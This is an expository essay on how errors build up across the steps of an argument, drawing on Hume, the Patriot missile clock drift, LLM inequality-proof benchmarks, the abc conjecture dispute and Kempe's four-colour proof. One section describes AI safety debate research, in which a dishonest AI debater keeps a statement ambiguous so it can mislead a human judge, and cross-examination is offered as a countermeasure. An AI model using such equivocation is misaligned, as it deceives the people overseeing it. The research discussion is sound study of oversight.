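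Henry Kyburg used a lottery to argue against agglomeration in 1961, and many philosophers have since joined him in rejecting the principle. Rejecting it leaves them with beliefs that cannot all be true. An obvious objection is that philosophers normally treat a handful of plausible but inconsistent claims as a problem to solve, and Kyburg's view seems to make this pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he could reply that an inconsistency spread over thousands of claims is tolerable, but one among four claims is a reason to give something up.

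The preface paradox arises as soon as an author remembers earlier mistakes, so unlike the lottery paradox, it doesn't need a rule about how probable a claim must be before one may believe it. Mathematical claims aren't a matter of chance, so a figure like 99.9% describes the reliability of the person who makes or checks them.

David Hume had made this point in the eighteenth century, in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He held that the rules of mathematics are certain but that people are apt to misapply them, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". The probability depends partly on how intricate the question is. Hume observed that merchants with long accounts seldom trust to the certainty of numbers, and rely on the structure of their accounts to expose mistakes. He also argued that the longest addition breaks down into additions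 of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Since nobody is certain of a long total, he concluded that even a single small addition is only probable.

Hume then argued that any estimate of one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs a correction, which needs another, and that this endless series of reductions must bring any belief down to nothing, however small each reduction is. The arithmetic is wrong, because a confidence of 90% that loses 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on never falls below 80%. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, raises a different objection, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to start the series.

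### When small errors stay small

Growing constants, like Hume's reductions, are harmless if the increases shrink fast enough. Petrick also gives the recurrence T(n) = 2T(n/2) + 1, with T(1) = 1, where joining two halves takes a single operation. The induction again gives cn + 1 where it needs cn, but this time the claim that T(n) is O(n) is true. The exact value is 2n − 1, so T(1,024) is 2,047. As n doubles from 1, the ratio T(n)/n goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and it never reaches 2 because each rise is half the one before. Petrick repairs the proof by using the slightly stronger bound T(n) ≤ cn − 1. The two halves then total at most cn − 2, and the extra operation brings this to at most cn − 1. A checker who rejected every proof whose bound rises at each level would reject this true claim along with the false one about merge sort.

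Errors can also cancel. If the Patriot's conversion had been equally likely to gain or lose 0.000000095 seconds on each tick, independently of the other ticks, the total error would typically have grown with the square root of the number of ticks. After 100 hours it would have been about 0.0002 seconds, which is 1,900 times the error of one tick instead of 3.6 million times. When a checker finds many small errors, their direction can therefore matter more than their size.

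Some calculations shrink earlier errors. You can find √2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1.5, the first step gives 1.41667. If somebody miscopies that as 1.4, the next two values are 1.41429 and 1.4142136, which is √2 to seven decimal places. But a calculation that doubles its error at each step turns an error of one millionth into an error of more than 1 after 20 steps.

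### Running error budgets

An error budget starts with the largest total error at which the conclusion still holds. The writer then records the error each step adds and the total so far, and the argument fails at the step where the total exceeds the limit. The Army had enough information to draw up an error budget for the Patriot two weeks before the Dhahran attack.

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours of continuous running. Its officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift grows steadily by 2.5 percentage points an hour, so it reaches that limit after 20 hours. Army officials didn't calculate this limit from the data. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users weren't running their batteries for 8 hours or more at a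 time.

A message to users on 21 February warned of "very long run times" but did not specify a length. Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so doing it every few hours would have kept the shift small. The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

An error budget lets a checker find drift while reading only a few lines at a time. Each line includes the total from the line before, so the checker only has to add one number and compare the result with the limit. In the merge sort proof, the constant written beside each level serves as this running total. If an argument's conclusion may be at most 10% uncertain, 20 steps with an uncertainty of 0.5% each use up the whole budget.

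Budgets of this kind are based on the worst case, so they also reject calculations in which the errors would have cancelled. They also depend on an accurate figure for a single step. At 99.9% per step, the probability that 200 independent steps are all right is 82%, compared with 37% at 99.5%. Yet a reviewer who checks 100 steps will most likely find no error at either rate.

Rechecking steps can at least reduce the chance of error in each one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 language models on logic proofs that a program can check mechanically. They found that models often write faulty inferences that the same models reject when given them in isolation. Rechecking single steps should therefore catch some of these errors, but the remaining uncertainties still add up.

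### Rounding and other faults in language models' proofs

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' solutions contain rounding and three other faults in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. They tested 29 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3, on their benchmark, IneqMath, which has 200 test problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medalists or people of equivalent skill. Each problem asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions.

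Five language models judged each solution. One compared the final answer with the correct one. Each of the others looked for one kind of fault: generalising from toy cases (a few convenient values), logical gaps, numerical approximation, or miscalculation. A solution had to pass all five judges. On average, the models being tested got the right answer to 43.0% of the problems but passed every judge on only 5.0%.

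In a later entry on IneqMath's leaderboard, from August 2025, GPT-5 answered 66.5% of the problems correctly and passed all the judges on 47.0%.

| Fault | Average failure rate in the original study | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gaps | 85.0% | 31.0% |
| Toy-case generalisation | 59.7% | 4.5% |
| Numerical approximation | 26.9% | 6.5% |
| Miscalculation | 6.8% | 2.0% |

These columns aren't directly comparable, because the original study limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) by default, while GPT-5 had 30,000. The limit seems to have mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.0% of the problems correctly under the 10,000-token limit, while a later version with 40,000 tokens answered 66.0% correctly. The judges also make mistakes. On solutions that people had labelled, the miscalculation judge was right 71% of the time, and the other three fault judges were right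 between 91% and 96% of the time.

A miscalculation is visible in the line that contains it, as when GPT-4o wrote in one solution that (1/2)³ is 1/6. Rounding is just as visible, but the line doesn't show whether it matters. Sheng and colleagues told the approximation judge to fail any solution that calculates with rounded values, even if the result is close. One such solution, by o3-mini, added three rounded terms, got 2.774 and concluded that the sum was greater than 1. Rounding had put the total off by about 0.002, so the comparison would have passed under an error budget. (The solution's serious fault was to infer the inequality for all values from two cases.) The 26.9% rate is therefore the share of solutions that calculate with rounded numbers at all, not an estimate of how often rounding builds up into a wrong result.

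The miscalculation judge has the opposite weakness. Its instructions suggest accepting an equation if the two sides differ by less than 0.01. A chain of 50 equalities in which each number is 0.009 larger than the one before could pass with a total error of 0.45.

Many logical gaps are also visible in one step. For example, one solution includes the claim that "a numerical check confirms" where the minimum lies but gives no numbers. A checker can object after reading only that line, but would need to read the rest of the solution to know whether the check appears elsewhere.

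Toy-case generalisation is harder to see when the restriction comes early in a solution than when the conclusion is next to the cases. In one solution that the toy-case judge wrongly accepted, the model set three variables equal at the start, used calculus to find the minimum for that case, and gave the result as the answer for all values. The calculus was correct for the restricted problem. A checker who reads only the last few lines cannot know that the restriction still applies, and the judge missed it even with the whole solution available.

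Rounding of this kind can't go unnoticed in a proof assistant such as Lean, because a proof that replaces √2 with a decimal must also prove how far apart the two are. This strictness was a serious obstacle in 2025, when the best specialised prover solved only 14.0% of IneqMath's problems in Lean, according to the benchmark's project page. By October 2026, *IneqAgent* (2026) had reported Lean proofs for 175 of 186 problems from four other collections of inequalities.

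## Words and symbols that change meaning between steps

In the false proof about merge sort, the phrase "a constant" refers to a different number at each level. Ordinary words can shift in the same way, as "free" did in the argument about the dentist. Such *equivocation*, the use of one word or symbol in two senses, is easy to miss when the two uses are several steps apart. Take this argument about a delivery:

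1. The shop delivers every order within three days.
2. Maya ordered a lamp on Friday.
3. So the lamp will arrive within three days of Friday (lines 1 and 2).
4. Monday is three days after Friday.
5. So the lamp will arrive by Monday (lines 3 and 4).

The shop counts only Monday to Friday, so line 1 is true if "day" means a working day, while line 4 is true if it means a calendar day. Three working days after Friday is Wednesday. If the lamp arrives then, the shop has kept its promise and line 5 is false.

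### One definition for every step

No single meaning of "day" makes the whole argument work. If it means a working day throughout, line 4 is false, because Monday is only one working day after Friday. If it means a calendar day throughout, line 1 is false, because the shop may take five calendar days over a Friday order. If it means a working day in lines 1 and 3 and a calendar day in line 4, lines 1 to 4 are all true, but line 5 doesn't follow from them. The faulty line is 1, 4 or 5 depending on what "day" means, so this is a spread error like the one in Anna's shopping plan.

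A reader can test for this error by substituting one definition for the word everywhere and rereading every step. If a step fails, the reader tries the next definition. If every step holds under the same definition, the word's ambiguity does no harm. Several doubtful words can require many more checks, since ten words with two senses each allow 1,024 combinations. The reader can skip most of these, though, because a word can cause this error only if it carries information from one step to another.

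A checker who sees only a few steps at a time can run the test too, as long as each step comes with the definition it relies on. A checker who sees only line 4 has no reason to object to it, but can reject it at once if it comes with the note "day = working day". A running total helps in the same way with rounding errors.

Symbols can change meaning as easily as words. Suppose a student wants to show that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4. Since *a* is even, *a* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Since *b* is even, *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. So *a* + *b* = 4*k*. But if *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, then *k* is 1 in the first equation and 2 in the second, and the sum is 6, which is not a multiple of 4. A proof assistant would introduce a new variable for each "for some whole number", so the student would get 2*k* + 2*m* and be unable to finish the proof.

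The test assumes that the writer had a definition in mind, or at least that a reader can list the likely ones. It is harder to apply when the writer has not yet settled on a definition.

### A debater who chooses the meaning later

In AI safety research, *debate* is a method in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. The judge may be unable to follow the whole argument, so in a recursive debate the two sides repeatedly narrow it to one subclaim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments from 2020 in which people played both the debaters and the judges.

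They found that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and decide later what it had meant. Suppose a debater argues that Maya's lamp will arrive by Monday because the shop delivers within three days. If the next round is about the shop's policy, the debater says these are working days, which matches the shop's terms. If the next round is about whether three days is soon enough, the debater says they are calendar days. Either explanation wins its round, and the judge hears only one of them, so the opponent can't point to a contradiction.

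Barnes and Christiano's remedy is *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which subclaim the debate went on to, and quote its answers to the judge. Here the opponent would ask whether weekends count. If the copy says no, the opponent argues that Monday is too early. If it says yes, the opponent argues that the shop never promised to count weekends.

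The copy can't choose the convenient answer because it doesn't know which answer will be convenient. A dishonest debater who hasn't settled the meaning will therefore sometimes contradict the copy under cross-examination, and the opponent can show the judge both statements. Police use the same idea when they question two suspects in separate rooms. A debater who has settled the meaning avoids the contradiction, but the error that was spread across several steps is now a false claim in one step, and the opponent can direct the debate there.

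Earlier work had shown that a judge with modest computing power could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, which includes problems whose only known proofs are exponentially long. No judge could compare every line of such a proof, so a debater could otherwise invent each line when asked for it. Cross-examination prevents this because saved copies of the debater have to give the same line whichever question led to it. However, both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano came to think that they had hoped for too much from these results.

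Cross-examination needs an exact copy of the debater from an earlier moment, which is possible with software but not with a person, who can't forget what has happened since. Every question takes computing time, and someone has to judge whether two answers really conflict. Honest debaters must settle details that may never matter, and if they are unsure about one, they may answer differently on two occasions without meaning to deceive. The opponent's questions can also give the copy a hint about where the debate went, unless the opponent asks about other branches too. Commitment also doesn't help when a debater commits to every detail of a long argument and neither side can find the flaw, which was the problem Barnes and Christiano could not solve.

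### How well language models resist equivocation

A debater or judge may also face an equivocating argument when nobody else is there to point out the shift in meaning. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models abandon correct answers when given such arguments. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 questions, each with one verifiable answer. Almost every question comes with ten arguments for a wrong answer, each built on a different fallacy, one of which is equivocation.

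Each test began with the plain question. If the model answered correctly, the researchers gave it the false claim without any argument, and they dropped the question if the model accepted it. Otherwise they tried to persuade the model in up to three rounds and repeated the question after each. The model passed if it never switched to a wrong answer, and an expression of uncertainty counted as a pass. The pass rates, averaged over four sets of questions, were:

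| Model | Equivocation | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 26.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 89.5% |

Equivocation was the most effective of the ten fallacies against all three Llama models, while appeals to authority were the most effective against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that resistance grows with a model's size holds for the average over all ten fallacies, but the 70B Llama did worse against equivocation than the 8B one on three of the four question sets.

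It is unclear how much of this is due to changes of meaning. The researchers built the arguments by mixing true facts from Wikipedia with false ones made up by DeepSeek-R1, so a model that accepted a conclusion may have done so only because it took an invented fact as true. The screening with the bare claim doesn't rule this out, because the claim was presented without the invented facts. A model could also pass by relying on recalled facts, without detecting any flaw in the argument. A control group of arguments with the same invented facts but no fallacy would make the test more informative.

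The models are also old. The researchers queried the closed ones between May and July 2025, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already dated. When they told GPT-4 to reason step by step on one set of questions, its pass rate rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for most fallacies, so the figures may be a poor guide to current models that reason before they answer. LoFa also doesn't test whether a model notices a shift of meaning in its own long argument, where it can't rely on a remembered answer.

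### The abc conjecture and a loop that does not close

A long dispute in number theory centres on the meaning of "the same". The *abc conjecture* is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once, is usually larger than c. For 4 + 9 = 13, for example, it is 2 × 3 × 13 = 78. For 3 + 125 = 128 it is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, because 125 and 128 are powers of small primes. The conjecture is that if we raise the product to any fixed power above 1, even 1.001, c is larger than the result in only finitely many cases. Many other important results would follow from it, as Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* explains.

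In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers with a claimed proof based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi, then published their conclusion that it had a serious defect. A journal published the four papers in 2021 after long refereeing, but the dispute continued. Project LANA (2026), an international group of mathematicians aiming to check the theory in Lean, gives this history in an interim report. The dispute concerns one passage in the third paper, where Mochizuki derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.

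IUT works with many copies of the same mathematical objects. To compare quantities from different copies, a mathematician has to say what in one copy corresponds to what in another. Scholze and Stix object that the proof needs several such identifications and that they cannot all hold at once.

For example, a trader might treat £1 as the same amount as $1.25, $1.25 as the same as ¥200, and ¥200 as the same as £2. Each choice is harmless by itself, since the trader may pick any rate for a single pair of currencies, but together they make £1 the same as £2. Once the trader has fixed the first two rates, ¥200 must equal £1 for all three to be consistent. Someone who overlooks this could "prove" that a £150 coat costs no more than £100 by applying the three conversions in reverse, which turns £150 into £75.

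In Scholze and Stix's diagram, six groups of objects form a hexagon, and the lines between them are the identifications. Two abstract objects are at the top, one from each side of the link that joins two copies of the theory's basic setting. Two copies of the real number line, on which the proof measures size, are at the bottom. The path down one side of the hexagon leaves sizes unchanged. The path down the other side multiplies them by the average of 1², 2², 3², up to n², where n depends on the set-up. For n = 10, that average is 38.5. The two paths would agree only with this factor inserted as a correction, which would make the final inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture.

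Scholze (2020) restated the objection in comments on a mathematics blog. The objects that Mochizuki copies include a group, or system of symmetries, that belongs to a certain curve. Mochizuki joins two copies of it by a "full poly-isomorphism", which is the set of all the ways to match them while preserving their structure. Scholze replied that to identify two objects you have to choose one way of matching them. For example, two sets of three elements can be matched in six ways, and using all six at once doesn't determine which element corresponds to which.

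Scholze and Stix had therefore merged all the copies of the group and gone through the proof again. A diagram *commutes* if all routes between any two of its points give the same result. Scholze asked for one diagram that commutes while the copies are separate but stops commuting when they are merged. He wrote that Mochizuki could not name one during a week in Kyoto.

The same day, the mathematician Taylor Dupuy replied to Scholze that this was a heuristic and not a disproof, because mathematicians often find one of two equivalent descriptions more useful than the other. Scholze agreed that equivalences can be powerful, but said there must then be something one can do with the second description and not with the first. Dupuy also criticized Mochizuki's notation, pointing out that many diagrams built from full poly-isomorphisms commute trivially, so saying that they commute has no content.

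### Mochizuki's reply and Joshi's third position

Mochizuki answers that his critics merged copies that have to stay distinct. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) explains why with a simplified model that links two copies of a number system by raising numbers to a power. For example, each whole number in the second copy could correspond to its cube in the first. This preserves multiplication, since 2 × 3 = 6 in the second copy and 8 × 27 = 216, the cube of 6, in the first. It doesn't preserve addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 but 8 + 27 = 35, which is not the cube of 5. As long as the copies have separate labels, 2 in the second can correspond to 8 in the first without contradiction. Without the labels, the correspondence becomes 2 = 8, so the contradiction in this model comes from merging the copies and not from the link.

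The proof still has to compare the two sides. According to Mochizuki, an algorithm can do this by using only what the copies share, which includes multiplication but not addition, and describing both of them within one common container. The description is slightly blurred, and IUT calls the sources of the blurring *indeterminacies*. To see what this is meant to achieve, let h be the size that the proof has to limit. The link multiplies h by some large number N. If the algorithm shows that the size has nevertheless grown by at most a small error e, then

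N·h ≤ h + e, and so h ≤ e/(N − 1).

This is a limit on h, and limits of this kind lead to the abc conjecture, but the error e has to be small. If e were as large as (N − 1)·h, the inequality would reduce to h ≤ h. Scholze and Stix believe that reconciling the two sides requires enough blurring to make the inequality useless in this way.

In effect, Scholze and Stix applied the single-definition test. They chose one meaning for "the same copy", reread the proof with it and found that the last comparison failed. Mochizuki replied that this meaning wasn't his, and that a failure under the wrong definition is not evidence against his argument. The test can settle a dispute only if both sides agree which definitions to try. A supporter of the proof still has to give a definition under which every step holds.

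Kirti Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) accepts neither position. Mochizuki's proof compares and averages over many of what he calls arithmetic holomorphic structures, the distinct settings that the labels are meant to keep apart. Joshi argues that the proof is incomplete because Mochizuki's account of these structures isn't precise enough to show that there are even two. In Joshi's view, Scholze and Stix recognised this problem but wrongly concluded that many such structures cannot exist.

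Scholze also thinks it matters whether the copies can really differ. In a 2020 survey, Joshi had stated that truly different curves can have the same group. Scholze wrote that if this were right, he could see how Mochizuki's strategy might have some chance of success. But he added that the statement contradicted one of Mochizuki's own theorems, and that Joshi had withdrawn it after checking with Mochizuki. Joshi's 2025 report still defends the existence of distinct structures.

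### The planned formalisation in Lean

To move a quantity from one copy to another in a Lean proof, the writer must specify what "same" means, either by proving that the copies are equal or by naming the map that connects them. Lean would reject a proof that silently switched between equality and the map, provided that the formal statements match those in the papers.

Project LANA began preparing in autumn 2023, and by 2026 it had reduced the dispute to one equation. Project LANA and Mochizuki both agree with Scholze and Stix that the hexagon doesn't commute, but the project doesn't think this alone refutes the proof. As its members understand the argument, the final inequality compares two quantities on the same side of the link, so nobody has to convert between the two sides. In terms of money, Mochizuki values one item twice in pounds, once directly and once by an elaborate appraisal.

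But somebody then has to prove that both valuations are of the same item. Mochizuki describes the two calculations as "tautologically equivalent". Project LANA translates this into a claim about two maps from one copy of the real line to another. The proof builds the first map directly and reconstructs the second from partial information, and the indeterminacies allow some choice in the reconstruction. The claim is that the two maps are equal for at least one permitted choice. Project LANA believes that the corollary, and with it the abc conjecture, would follow from this equation. It finds the equation "not manifestly false" but has no proof of it.

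One property that Mochizuki cites in support is that the algorithm's output is linked to its input by isomorphisms, which are matches that preserve structure. Project LANA observes that any two objects of this kind are isomorphic, so "linked" adds nothing if it means only that an isomorphism exists. Formalising the property in Lean will require a more exact definition. Many of the project's members think the original paper contains no proof that could be formalised, but not all of them agree. Hoshi, one of the five core members, was on Mochizuki's side in the 2018 discussions and now works with him on a separate formalisation.

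The two efforts have begun to exchange code. After a meeting in San Diego in February 2026, Adam Topaz of Project LANA wrote a Lean skeleton of the logic up to the disputed point. Mochizuki's group used it to draft code for the missing part, but that draft still contained many black boxes, parts nobody had yet filled in. Project LANA released its own code with the interim report in July. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), a statement from the project's host in Japan, says that the group is still suspending judgment on whether there is a real gap or its members do not yet understand the theory deeply enough.

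Mochizuki (2025) had already called formalisation in Lean an important goal. His plan of April 2026 has five stages. The first covers the disputed passage, the second the proof of Theorem 3.11, and the others the earlier papers, two decades of background results and the final numerical estimates. In April his group was still early in the first stage, and Mochizuki wrote that the code needed more detail before the public could use it. He considers the logic of the passage simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without misreadings. Completing the first stage would not check the proof of Theorem 3.11.

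Translation into Lean can now be fast. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. But mathematicians had long agreed on what each part of that proof claims. For the disputed passage of IUT, Project LANA spent more than a year working out which statement needs a proof.

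Most specialists still regard the abc conjecture as open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring the wider field together, partly around approaches that don't depend on the disputed theory.

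## Kempe's four-colour proof: two valid moves that cannot both be made

In the currency example, the trader could safely use any one of the exchange rates but not all three together. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem fails in a similar way. Kempe recolours two parts of a map. Each change is correct by itself, but making both can give neighbouring countries the same colour. Nobody disputes this error, and a map with nine countries is enough to show it.

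The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane or a sphere so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Each country must be a single connected piece, and two countries are neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 after noticing that four colours were enough for the counties of England. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, Kempe was a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge under Arthur Cayley, and he published his proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*.

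### Remove a country, colour the rest, put it back

Kempe's plan was to remove a country with at most five neighbours, colour the smaller map, then put the country back and give it a colour none of its neighbours has. The smaller map can be coloured the same way, so countries are removed until only one is left, then put back one by one. According to *The Four-Color Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on the history of the problem, Kempe pictured covering the country with a paper patch and extending the surrounding borders until they met at a point on it.

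Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. As Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains, Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. If such a map has c countries, p meeting points and b borders, Euler's formula gives c + p = b + 2. Three borders meet at each point and each border has two ends, so 3p = 2b. Combining the two equations gives

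2b/c = 6 − 12/c.

Each border belongs to two countries, so the left-hand side is the average number of borders per country. This average is less than 6, so at least one country has five or fewer borders.

If the neighbours of the removed country use only three colours, that country can take the fourth. The difficult cases are therefore those in which it has four or five neighbours that use all four colours.

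### Four neighbours and one swap

Suppose the removed country, X, has a red neighbour to the north, a blue one to the east, a green one to the south and a yellow one to the west. The northern neighbour and every country that can be reached from it by passing only through red and green countries form a red-green chain, now called a *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because neighbours within the chain still differ and any country just outside it is blue or yellow, since a red or green one would have been part of the chain.

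If the southern neighbour is not in this chain, the swap turns the northern one green and leaves the southern one green, so X can be red. If the southern neighbour is in the chain, a path of red and green countries runs from north to south and, together with X, forms a ring that separates east from west. The blue-yellow chain that starts at the eastern neighbour can't cross this ring, so swapping its colours turns the eastern neighbour yellow and leaves the western one yellow. X can then be blue.

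This argument is sound. It makes only one swap, and it doesn't use any fact about the chains after making it.

### Five neighbours and two swaps

Now let the neighbours of X be, in order, A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue), the labels used by Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. If A and C are in different red-yellow chains, or A and D are in different red-green chains, one swap again frees a colour. In the remaining case, a red-yellow chain joins A to C and a red-green chain joins A to D. Kempe's argument then goes like this:

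1. The red-yellow chain from A to C, together with X, separates B from D and E. So B's blue-green chain contains neither D nor E.
2. The red-green chain from A to D, together with X, separates E from B and C. So E's blue-yellow chain contains neither B nor C.
3. Swap blue and green in B's chain. By line 1, B turns green and the other four neighbours keep their colours.
4. Swap blue and yellow in E's chain. By line 2, E turns yellow and the other four neighbours keep their colours.
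5. The neighbours of X are now red, green, yellow, green and yellow, so X can be blue.

Lines 1 and 2 are both true of the original colouring, and either swap would be valid on its own. But the swap in line 4 relies on line 2, which describes the colouring before the swap in line 3 changed it.

### A nine-country map that defeats the proof

Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which Kempe's method fails. As Sipka describes, a country in B's chain borders a country in E's chain, and the two swaps turn both countries blue.

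A smaller map is easier to follow on paper. It has the same pattern of borders as a map that Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, took from a 1998 book by Rudolf and Gerda Fritsch. Countries A, B, C, D and E form a ring, in that order, around country X. Outside the ring, P borders the whole outer side of B and also touches A and C, while Q borders the whole outer side of E and also touches A and D. P and Q share a border on the outer side of A. The last country, S, surrounds all the others.

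| Country | Neighbours other than X | Original colour | After B's swap only | After E's swap only | After both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E, P, Q | red | red | red | red |
| B | A, C, P | blue | green | blue | green |
| C | B, D, P, S | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| D | C, E, Q, S | green | green | green | green |
| E | A, D, Q | blue | blue | yellow | yellow |
| P | A, B, C, Q, S | green | blue | green | **blue** |
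| Q | A, D, E, P, S | yellow | yellow | blue | **blue** |
| S | C, D, P, Q | red | red | red | red |

The red-yellow chain A–Q–S–C joins A to C, and the red-green chain A–P–S–D joins A to D, so this is Kempe's remaining case. B's blue-green chain consists of B and P, and E's blue-yellow chain consists of E and Q. Swapping the colours on either of these two chains alone gives a valid colouring, but swapping them on both turns P and Q blue, and P and Q are neighbours.

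Rechecking the map before the second swap doesn't help. Once P is blue, it no longer belongs to the red-green chain that separated E from C. E's blue-yellow chain now runs E–Q–P–C, so swapping it turns E yellow but also C blue. The neighbours of X are then red, green, blue, green and yellow, which leaves no colour for X. The map is symmetrical, so starting with E fails in the same way. In *Percy John Heawood*, Dirac quotes Heawood's description of the problem: "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail".

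The error arises because the red-yellow and red-green chains cross at S. If the two chains shared only A, the first would separate B's blue-green chain from the green countries in the second. The first swap would then leave the second chain intact, and line 4 would hold.

Four colours are still enough for this map. Once B and P have been swapped, swapping red and green in D's chain, which now consists of D and S, leaves E with no green neighbour, so E can turn green by itself. The neighbours of X are then red, green, yellow, red and green, so X can be blue. According to PlanetMath's *Kempe chain*, it is generally safe to swap one chain at a time and then look at the map afresh. This guarantees only that the colouring stays valid. Gethner and colleagues wrote in 2009 that nobody knew whether some series of swaps always frees a colour.

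### Premises that go out of date

Line 2 of Kempe's argument is an *outdated premise*: it was true when he established it, but he used it after the situation it described had changed. Anna's £40 was another. The same error is common in programming. Suppose a program has to remove the repeated names from this list:

Ann, Ben, Ann, Cem, Ben, Dee

It correctly finds that the third and fifth entries are repeats. It deletes the third entry, and every later entry moves up one place. Then it deletes the fifth entry, which is now Dee. The list still contains Ben twice and has lost Dee, who appeared only once. Either deletion would have been right by itself. Both would have worked if it had deleted the fifth entry first, because that doesn't move the third.

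The order of the swaps can matter in Kempe's method too. Gethner and colleagues found a colouring of the Fritsch map in which one order frees a colour and the other doesn't.

Dirac locates Kempe's mistake in the single sentence where Kempe makes both swaps. A reader who treats that sentence as one step could therefore call the step wrong. But if it is split into lines 3 and 4, each line has a reason that looks sufficient, and which one fails depends on which swap comes first. This makes the mistake a spread error. Kempe did not consider chains that cross, so the mistake can equally be described as an omitted case, a fault that also occurs in AI-written proofs.

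To catch the error, a checker needs each premise to be labelled with the colouring it describes. If c₀ is the original colouring and c₁ is the colouring after the first swap, line 2 becomes "in c₀, E's blue-yellow chain contains neither B nor C", while line 4 needs the same claim about c₁. A checker who sees only those two lines can then see that the labels don't match.

The writer then has to show that the claim carries over from c₀ to c₁. Some facts carry over easily. For example, swapping blue and green can't affect a red-yellow chain, so the separation in line 1 still holds after the first swap. But the swap can break a red-green chain or extend a blue-yellow one, as happens on the nine-country map. A proof assistant would require this argument, because c₀ and c₁ would be different functions from countries to colours and a theorem about one would not automatically apply to the other.

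### Why the proof stood for eleven years

Dirac writes that everyone concerned seems to have accepted the proof until Heawood refuted it. The mathematician Story had read it before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe then published two simplified versions, which corrected minor errors but kept the fatal one, according to *The Four-Color Theorem*. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1881. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that Peter Guthrie Tait's 1880 proof was also wrong and also went unrefuted for 11 years.

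Sipka suggests that the way Kempe presented his proof helped to hide the mistake. Kempe's paper is almost entirely prose. Its 16 diagrams are simple, mostly illustrate definitions, and never show the argument applied to a complicated map. A reader who sketched the two chains would also have had little reason to make them cross, and the proof works if they don't.

Testing the four-colour theorem on examples could not have exposed the problem, because the theorem is true and no map needs five colours. Abel could refute Cauchy's theorem with a series whose sum had a jump, but a critic of Kempe needed a map on which his method failed. Such maps are fairly hard to find, and all of them have at least nine countries.

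Kempe's method usually works even on maps where it can fail. Its success depends on the order in which countries are removed and put back, so Gethner and colleagues had five groups program it independently and try many orders. On the nine-country Fritsch map, the groups tried all 362,880 orders. Four groups reported failure rates of about 14%, and the fifth reported 3.6%. Gethner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the groups wrote their programs or calculated the rates. On Heawood's map, where the groups sampled orders at random, failure rates ranged from about 0.4% to 7%. On a 17-country map that Alfred Errera published in 1921, they ranged from about 3% to 11%.

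Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it. Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found it again in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper.

### What survived

In the paper that refuted Kempe, Heawood proved that five colours are enough for every map. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) points out that Kempe's four-neighbour argument can be adapted to prove this. Suppose X has five neighbours, all of different colours. If no chain in the colours of the first and third neighbours joins them, swapping the two colours in the first neighbour's chain frees a colour for X. If one does, it separates the second neighbour from the fourth, so swapping their two colours in the second neighbour's chain frees a colour for X. Only one swap is needed, so no earlier swap can make its premise false.

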